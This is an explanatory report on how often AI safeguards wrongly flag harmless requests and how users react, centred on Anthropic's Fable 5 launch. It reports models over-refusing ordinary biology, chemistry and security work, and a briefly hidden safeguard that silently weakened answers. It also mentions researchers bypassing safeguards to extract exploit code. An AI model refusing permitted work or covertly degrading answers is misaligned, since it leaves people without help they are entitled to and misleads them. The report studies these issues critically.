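# How false accusations by AI safeguards change user behavior and trust

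## What is a false accusation by an AI safeguard, and how common is it?

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents try to stop people from using them to make weapons, break into computers or commit fraud. They rely on safeguards, which are mechanisms that detect suspected misuse and act on it. Some safeguards are built into the model itself, which the developer trains to decline certain requests. The others use classifiers, smaller automated systems that score requests or replies for likely harm, and act when a score passes a threshold the developer has chosen.

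AI safeguards let some misuse through, and they also stop people who have done nothing wrong. A false positive occurs when a safeguard treats a harmless request or person as harmful. It becomes a false accusation when the user notices and takes it as a sign of being suspected. Not every false positive has this effect, since a student whose chemistry question is refused may assume it was a glitch and rephrase. But some people may stop using the product, switch to a tool with weaker safeguards, or learn to disguise their requests. An error rate alone doesn't measure these reactions.

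### From a refusal to a report to the police

The most familiar action a safeguard takes is a refusal, in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A softer action is fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 does this with some biology queries. When an agent is carrying out a task, the safeguard may interrupt it. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex have to review the flagged action before the task continues, while a task sent through the API, the interface for other companies' software, just stops.

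More severe safeguards act on the person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such step, in which the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, those with both harmless and harmful uses, from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The next steps, in order of severity, are a warning, suspension of the account and a report to the authorities.

Some safeguards operate out of users' sight. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that block in real time, along with offline monitoring in which more powerful classifiers check for attempts to get round the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models without telling the affected users, a choice it later reversed and apologised for.

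Users cannot feel accused by a hidden limit until they find out about it. A warning or suspension is almost certain to feel like an accusation because it concerns the user's own conduct, and a report to the police literally is one. Refusals and fallbacks lie somewhere in between, and whether they feel like accusations probably depends on their wording and frequency. This ordering is inferred rather than measured. The closest evidence is a study by Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago, who examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how those tools moderate content. One user wrote of being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it". The posts show that some users react this way, but not how many, because people who post complaints are not a representative sample.

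### Why most flags can be wrong

Four quantities describe how well a safeguard sorts requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags. The base rate is the share of all requests that really are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, and this is the figure that matters to anyone deciding how to treat a flagged user. It follows from the other three. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

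$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A safeguard that catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would raise 95 correct flags and about 5,000 wrong ones. Roughly 98% of the flagged requests would therefore be harmless, which is a precision of just under 2%. This happens without any malfunction, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a small error rate on them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

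Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would help far more, but about 84% of flags would still be wrong. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.0095%, close to the base rate of harmful requests.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real rate surely differs by subject. The example also counts requests, whereas suspensions apply to accounts. Developers can reduce false accusations by waiting for several flags before acting against an account, if the errors are independent of one another. But a biologist whose ordinary work triggers the same classifier every morning collects flags as steadily as someone with bad intentions would, so waiting does little to protect her.

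### Mistakes, margins and rules

People complain of "false positives" in different situations. Sometimes the classifier mistakenly scores a request as dangerous when its developer wanted to allow it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses the term only for this case, which it describes as "uses the classifier is not intended to block".

Developers sometimes choose to block requests they know are probably harmless. Attackers disguise harmful requests, so a classifier that allows everything that looks innocent will also allow some of those. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are likely benign, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

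Sometimes the user has merely run into a rule they dislike. For example, Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development could apply to an AI researcher with honest purposes. Anthropic wanted to restrict that kind of help, so a more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome.

The meaning of a developer's claim about false positives depends on how it defines them. When Anthropic explained the safety margin for Fable 5, it called the harmless requests caught there false positives, but the Fable 5.1 card distinguished such requests from false positives. Under the narrower definition, a developer can truthfully report fewer false positives while its users get just as many refusals as before. A user whose harmless request is refused can't tell whether the cause was a mistake or the safety margin, and both are false positives in the ordinary sense. Complaints seldom reveal the cause either.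 Fiction writers said on Reddit that filters had blocked violence in their historical and fantasy stories, and any of those blocks could have been an error, a precaution or the policy working as written.

### The rates that developers publish

The system cards of 2026, the safety documents that developers issue with new models, are of limited help in estimating how common false accusations are. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a chart showing that the model over-refuses, or refuses harmless requests, less than its predecessors. But OpenAI built the tests in that part of the card from deliberately hard cases and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also tested the model without the surrounding safeguards, so the results leave out whatever the classifiers block in daily use. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 likewise compares models. It reports fewer false positives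 than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

Two papers by Anthropic researchers give figures for real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content and called the list a constitution. They had a language model generate examples of each kind and trained two classifiers on them, one for requests and one for replies. Their prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in tuning it they put resistance to attack ahead of almost everything else. As a result, it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

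They lowered the figure with a much longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds and more varied training data. An improved system for the same weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version for chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor published a year later, splits the work into stages. The first stage screens all traffic with a test that reuses the model's internal activity and takes very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and a combined score then determines whether to refuse. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In a shadow test, in which the system scores live traffic without acting on it, this design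 flagged 0.05% of queries over one month from December 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.38% they set beside it. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across conversations, for chemical weapons only, while the 0.05% is the share of single queries flagged, and a conversation usually holds several queries. In the 2026 paper's own comparison, a system of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third, and wrongful refusals probably fell somewhat over that year. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Resistance to attack improved more clearly. Serious vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts by hired testers, although that rests on 13 discoveries against the old system and one against the new.

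The 0.05% and 0.073% figures both include correct refusals, so neither is strictly a false positive rate. Wrongly refused queries made up at most 0.05% of the traffic in the test that produced the lower figure. Under the worked example's assumptions (1 in 10,000 queries is harmful, and 95% of those are caught), a 0.05% refusal rate would flag 500 of every million queries, 95 correctly and about 405 wrongly. About four in five flagged queries would be harmless, even though 0.05% is among the lowest rates any developer has published.

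If flags were randomly distributed across queries, someone who sends 1,000 queries a year would have about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Anthropic also estimated that the Fable 5 limits on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure doesn't show how many people would be affected either, because the percentage would be the same whether the limits affected one researcher a hundred times or a hundred researchers once each.

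### Benchmarks of over-refusal

Outside researchers cannot see users' conversations with a model, so they write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and count the refusals. An early set, XSTest, has 250 such prompts, including one about the routine computing task of killing a Python process. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran ten public collections through six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and trickier set of 1,187 harmless prompts. The refusal rate on a benchmark thus depends at least as much on the prompts as on the model, and none of these figures is an estimate of how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use.

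Jordan also separated refusals that the model wrote from requests that a provider's classifier stopped. Across all 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful, Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and the classifier in front of it blocked another 794 requests. Scoring only the model's replies would therefore miss about half of the combined total, and nearly three quarters on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts. Searching replies for stock refusal phrases is also misleading. It gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models agreed on 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers.

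The same prompt does not always get the same treatment. Jordan gave each model the refused prompts four more times, leaving out the harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts with usable results drew both refusals and answers. These shares vary a lot with the scoring rule, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude. They are consistent with what Gao and colleagues found on Reddit, where users complained that identical requests led to different decisions.

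### Who gets flagged

A safeguard that most users never notice can still block chemists often, because false flags are more common on chemistry questions, especially advanced ones. The same chemical-weapons classifiers that added 0.38 points on general conversations blocked 3.4% of 1,000 ordinary users' chemistry queries, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Sharma and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.50% on exam-style chemistry questions from the MMLU test and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA test. They attribute the difference to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness.

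Some models also refuse harmless biology requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording but different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control. They gave each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026, and used a separate set of 15 blatantly harmful prompts to check that a model could refuse at all. The models refused 20.0% of the harmless versions overall, but almost no individual model had a refusal rate close to that average.

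| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Blatantly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 refused every blatantly harmful prompt and very few harmless ones, so a model does not need a high false positive rate to catch the obvious cases. A safety margin is meant to catch disguised requests, which are harder to detect and which the benchmark did not test. In the benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused harmless work more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 with no visible benefit, since both versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous tier.

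Refusal rates varied widely even within protein design. Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. A professional enzyme designer would conclude that their whole profession was under suspicion. In automated work, one refusal can also stop every step that follows. If each step had a 33% chance of refusal and the steps were independent, a five-step job would finish about one time in eight.

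*BioFirewall* (2026) found that newer models have the problem too, even when the task, screening genetic sequences for danger, is itself a safety measure. Out of 100 harmless sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Yet Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate of Jordan's six models on FalseReject, at 45.2%. A model's general over-refusal score is apparently a poor guide to how it will respond to people in a particular profession.

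There is much less evidence on languages and social groups. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected neutral Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, translated it into Chinese, and asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat it every two weeks. They also ran the text through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems, and refusals clustered heavily by topic. DeepSeek's model often refused subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which looks more like a rule than a mistake, and GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose sharply in August 2025. Dai and colleagues also cite earlier audits in which AI moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag identity-related content. People who often write about their own religion or ethnicity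 are presumably wrongly flagged more often than others. But the audits and the Wikipedia test counted texts and did not track how often safeguards stop the people who write them.

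## What happened when Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it knew would block a lot of harmless work. By September it had changed them four times, twice increasing the number of harmless requests they flagged and twice reducing it. Anthropic's posts are its own account, but they explain in some detail how it decided how many false positives to accept.

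### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic considered the underlying model dangerous. In April it had given an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software, through Project Glasswing. In June, the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5, the same model with new classifiers. The classifiers targeted cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

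When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), flagged requests from software companies using Fable 5 through the API failed with a stated reason unless the company had set up a fallback.

Biology had the broadest block. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the models beat specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a small virus's outer shell, even though they had no training for the task. Drug developers use this virus to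 deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose.

Users noticed the blocking at once. A reporter for *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and was switched to Opus 4.8, with a notice that the safety measures "may flag safe, normal content as well". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a downgrade, though Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. Claburn (2026) collected similar complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*,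 which summarizes Fast Company's reporting, adds examples involving sheep RNA data, CV editing and a shopping list.

Anthropic meant to block nearly all biology, so flagging the protein question was intended, but flagging a shopping list was a mistake. That flag may have come from text the user never typed. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from later in the year, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, files and search results.

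### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also limited help with frontier AI development, and Anthropic at first hid these limits from users. According to the original system card passage, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or retraining a small part of the model. The user would get a deliberately worse answer instead of having the flagged request handed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

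Anthropic later argued for secrecy on the grounds that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until it gets through. To withstand this, a visible safeguard must also block harmless requests that are similar to harmful ones. A hidden safeguard doesn't show attackers when they have triggered it, so the developer can aim it more narrowly and flag very few people by mistake. If the number of false positives were all that mattered, this would be a good argument for hiding every safeguard.

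Hidden false positives do a different kind of harm from visible ones because users can't tell that they happened. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026), who owned a small travel site and had trained his own ranking model, wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about the model, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had weakened the answer. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, points out that people can work around a block they see, but after a hidden one they blame their own prompt or data. They also can't report the mistake to the developer.

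The secrecy also harmed people whose requests never triggered the safeguard. Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page document that the safeguard existed, but not when it was acting. Anyone working near AI development therefore had a reason to suspect any disappointing answer. Anthropic expected the safeguard's effects to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but that estimate leaves out this wider suspicion.

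Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism spread within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. All three were reacting to a published policy, and none could have shown that the safeguard had wrongly flagged their own requests, because it left no trace.

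Anthropic reversed itself in less than two days. In a post on 11 June, it called the hidden design "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean flagging more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed it but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. In a note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly but wrote that this "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". In replies to Anthropic's post, one user said the company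 had destroyed people's trust in it, while others were glad that they could now tell which model had answered each prompt.

### What the launch figures measure

Published figures for how often the fallbacks occur differ widely. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Developments Today gives a figure of about 0.05% of queries and attributes it to Anthropic, but that figure does not appear in the launch post.

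Both figures could be true, since a session can contain many queries. If 5% of sessions had one flagged query each, flags would make up 0.05% of queries only if the average session had 100 queries. Coding agents may call a model that often in a single job, but people chatting with it rarely do. The smaller figure may instead refer only to the safeguard on AI development. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden version of that safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, and the 0.05% was quoted alongside an explanation of why a visible version has to flag more requests. This reading is a guess, and Anthropic's launch post supports only the session figure.

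The session figure includes correct flags and averages over very different users. If fallbacks were spread evenly, a 5% rate would give someone with 20 sessions a month about a 64% chance of seeing at least one that month. In practice, a novelist might never have seen one, while a biologist would have seen them in almost every working session.

### The July classifier and the four kinds of security work

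On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

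Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass had done little harm. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

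A safety margin blocks some harmless requests so that a minor bypass reaches only harmless material. Anthropic says that is what happened here, but programmers still ended up with a stricter filter. If governments treat every bypass as a failure, developers have a reason to keep widening the margin, regardless of the effect on users. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could weaken that incentive. It compares what a jailbreak makes possible with what existing tools already offer, and gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing.

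Around the same time Anthropic published the rules that its cybersecurity classifiers follow. They sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, exporting stolen data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until it can limit access to known good users |
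| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols for research, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some blocks will still occur |

Anthropic concedes that in high-risk dual use, the difference between legitimate and harmful work is who does it and with what authorisation. A classifier that processes only the text has no access to a penetration tester's signed permission from her client.

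The block on low-risk work is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote that when many available models can find a vulnerability, it is beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. Yet Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of requests in the category that includes finding such vulnerabilities. This does little to stop attackers, who can use other tools, and it slows defenders down. The block can only be justified indirectly, on the grounds that a generous margin here catches disguised requests from the more dangerous categories.

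The classifier can misclassify even requests in the benign category, because some permitted uses closely resemble prohibited ones. For example, Anthropic prohibits debugging malware but allows reverse engineering it, and an analyst studying a virus would submit much the same code as a criminal repairing one.

### Fewer biology flags from August

On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution, its list of allowed and forbidden content, to spell out exemptions for harmless uses in much more detail. It also took advice from experts, retrained the classifier on new examples, and then checked that harmful and dual-use research questions still generally triggered the safeguard. At least part of the reduction therefore came from the classifier getting better at telling requests apart, rather than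 from a more lenient threshold.

People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5, so a virologist could have seen almost no change despite the 85% fall in the total. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

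Fable 5.1 brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity in September, but two news outlets described it differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two claims differ. Neither outlet gave the starting rate, so readers cannot calculate how often the safeguards still interrupt a security team.

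By late 2026 the current model was Fable 5.2, and Anthropic still warned in *Claude Fable 5.2* that weaker models would handle many cybersecurity and biology queries. It told users to "expect high fallback rates" for routine security tasks. Teams with legitimate work could apply to verification programmes for adjusted safeguards. After a fallback, the conversation stays on an Opus model until the user switches back. The flagged text may then trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching. Users can turn off automatic switching so that a flag pauses the conversation instead.

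To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before the model produces any output. It doesn't charge when its cybersecurity classifier blocks a request at the same stage. Anthropic says the categories it charges for have its lowest false positive rates, which implies that mistakes are more common in cybersecurity. But if it is using the narrow definition of a false positive from its Fable 5.1 system card, a drug designer may be charged for a blocked request that Anthropic doesn't count as a mistake.

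### Release with a wide margin, or wait?

Anthropic defends the launch by comparing it with a delay. Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have postponed general access to Fable 5 by "weeks or months". During that time biologists would have had Opus 4.8, which is also what they got for biology under the wide margin. On this comparison almost nobody was worse off, since biologists could use Fable 5 for everything else and people in other fields got a better model immediately.

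Based on its tests, Anthropic also judged that without safeguards the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It placed the model below its threshold for replacing world-leading specialists, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The safeguards held up fairly well under attack. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful uses, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A developer short of time has good reason to block too much when a wrongly blocked request leads to a weaker answer but a missed harmful one could lead to catastrophe.

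Critics can answer with results that Anthropic itself reported. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. These are a company's figures for its own product, but they indicate what outside biologists could have gained from the model without the block. Security staff have a similar complaint, because Anthropic lists incident response among the harmless work that its classifiers sometimes block by mistake. Their complaint is more urgent during an attack.

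The comparison with a delay also weakens over time. Everyday health questions became much easier to ask after 59 days, which fits "weeks or months". Professional biologists were still waiting in late 2026, by then because Anthropic had decided to restrict dual-use work until it could verify who was asking, rather than because the classifier was unfinished. The benefits of an early launch don't justify that decision, though it may still be right if the block prevents enough harm to outweigh the research it holds up. Anthropic has published no estimate of either.

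The comparison doesn't cover the hidden safeguard. A biologist who fell back to Opus 4.8 knew which model had answered and could judge the answer accordingly. But an AI researcher who got a weakened answer under Fable 5's name might have relied on that answer, which could have left her worse off than having no Fable 5.

### Did users leave?

In its posts about Fable 5, Anthropic doesn't say how many people cancelled, used the model less or moved to a competitor after a fallback. It also doesn't say how many users contested a flag or how often it agreed with them, although it invited such reports from the first week. The nearest thing to evidence of switching is Joseph Perla's remark to Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Perla's company routes requests between models, so its customers can already switch easily, and he benefits when they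 do.

Usage figures would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic released them. The export controls made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks, starting three days after launch. Anthropic had also planned from the start to remove the model from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge for it separately, and after the suspension those plans included only limited use until 7 July. A fall in use that summer could reflect the false positives, the suspension or the price. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to compare users whose harmless requests it had flagged with similar users whose requests had gone through.

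## Do people stop using a chatbot that refuses them?

No such comparison is public for Fable 5, but Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics has made a similar one for older chatbots. In about half of the cases that were precise enough to judge, a refusal made people less likely to send another message. The comparison includes both deserved and mistaken refusals, and it covers only the next message, so it doesn't measure how many people leave for good.

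Simply comparing people who got refusals with people who got answers would be misleading, because refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send them tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get. An experiment would solve this, but the developer would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose. Companies that rent a model through an API can't run the experiment because they don't control what the model refuses.

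### Using chance in place of an experiment

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next, as Jordan also found. Kireyev (2026) used this randomness in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"). For example, two people (or one person twice) sent Vicuna-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, identically worded requests for a violent speech of the kind gangsters give to their younger brothers. The user left after the refusal but carried on after the answer. One pair proves nothing, but across thousands of conversations this randomness works much like random assignment in a trial.

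Two public collections supplied about 354,000 English conversations with 15 models. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a demo site where people tried out various models in 2023, and WildChat contains conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. Kireyev analysed only the conversations whose opening prompt scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation filter, which rates text for possible harm and gives plainly harmless prompts scores close to zero.

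Kireyev estimated the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that got one. This is the share of those users who sent another message, minus the share who would have sent one if the chatbot had answered. The second share must be estimated because nobody can observe the same conversation with both a refusal and an answer.

One way to estimate the effect of a refusal is to compare users who sent similar prompts. Software converts each opening prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kireyev paired refused prompts with answered ones that had similar embeddings and risk scores, then compared what the two users in each pair did next. But many prompts have no close match, so the method leaves them out.

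The main results therefore come from a method that uses every conversation. It involves one statistical model that predicts how likely a user is to continue after an answer, written *m*, and another that predicts how likely the chatbot is to refuse the prompt, written *e*. If *Y* is 1 when the user sends another message and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of refused conversations, the estimated effect is:

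$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}}(Y-m)\;-\sum_{\text{answered}}\frac{e}{1-e}\,(Y-m)\right]$$

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. The second sum tests the same predictions on users who got an answer and corrects for any error. It gives the most weight to answered prompts of the kind the chatbot usually refuses, since those most resemble the refused ones.

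Ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contain the same prompt, word for word. It asks for an episode of a cartoon series in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. After one of the refusals, the user left. The predicted chance that this user would have continued after an answer was 29%, so the conversation adds 0 − 0.29 to the first sum.

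These results assume that nothing besides the prompt's content and risk score influences both the refusal and the user's next move. That could be wrong, because a prompt might contain signs of a jailbreak that the embedding misses but the chatbot reacts to, and people who write jailbreaks may be unusually persistent. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to undo each matched result. By convention, a result is strong if the factor would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal within a pair. Six of the 13 main estimates met that standard, but the main method found no clear effect for two of them, so only four of the seven losses it did find are strong by this measure.

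### What one refusal costs

Four of the models served more than one group of users, so there are 19 estimates in all. Thirteen of these, covering 11 models, were precise enough to use, and seven of those thirteen show a loss of between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The two middle columns below were calculated from Kireyev's published figures by simple arithmetic.

| Model and sample | Would continue after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Loss in points (95% interval) |
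|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 28% | 14% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts only | 10% | 7% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) |

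Most of these users would have stopped after one reply anyway, but of those who would have continued, between a quarter and a half stopped because of a refusal.

The other six estimates show no clear effect, but they don't establish that users don't mind refusals. With GPT-4.1 mini the estimated loss was only 0.2 points, but by the same arithmetic no more than about 2% of its users would have continued after an answer, so refusals could have driven very few away. The same was true of GPT-4o mini on general traffic, where the figure was about 3%. On risky prompts its estimated loss was 4.9 points, with an interval too wide to rule out zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a gain of 8.2 points, with an interval from a loss of 5.9 to a gain of 22.2. Kireyev traced the gain to persistent users resubmitting what the model had refused.

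The clearest null result came from the original Llama-13b, the only model in the study without any chat or safety training. This fits the idea that people react specifically to refusals from safety-trained models. But it is only one model, and the result depends on how refusals are labelled. GPT-5.4 mini did most of the labelling, and when Kireyev used a different judge model, WildGuard, Llama-13b showed a small loss too. Six of the seven original losses remained with WildGuard, but Vicuna-13b's shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

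On risky prompts, users of Koala-13b, another early open-weight chatbot, continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, the gap was 3 points, with an interval that just includes zero, so nearly all of the original gap came from what people had asked. The adjustment barely changed the GPT-4 estimates, but for GPT-4o mini on risky prompts it turned an apparent 2-point gain into the 4.9-point loss. A company that looks only at how long its refused users stay could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of refusals.

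GPT-4o appears twice in the table because WildChat supplied two samples of its conversations. Both samples come from the same version of the model on the same site in overlapping months, but a refusal lowered the rate at which users continued by 7.6 points in one and 2.9 in the other. Kireyev concludes that the size of the drop depends partly on the users. The labels exaggerate the contrast between the samples, since the analysis of "general traffic" also kept only prompts scoring above 0.01. After an answer, users in the first sample would have continued 18% of the time and those in the second 10%. Refusals therefore reduced continuation by 42% and 29% in relative terms, a much smaller difference than the one in points. The two intervals also overlap, so some of the remaining difference may be chance.

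Even the larger loss is small across all users, so a developer watching total usage could easily miss it. The general sample held 14,848 GPT-4o conversations, of which 540 both scored above the cutoff and began with a refusal. A loss of 7.6 percentage points on those 540 means refusals ended about 41 conversations early, or 0.3% of the sample.

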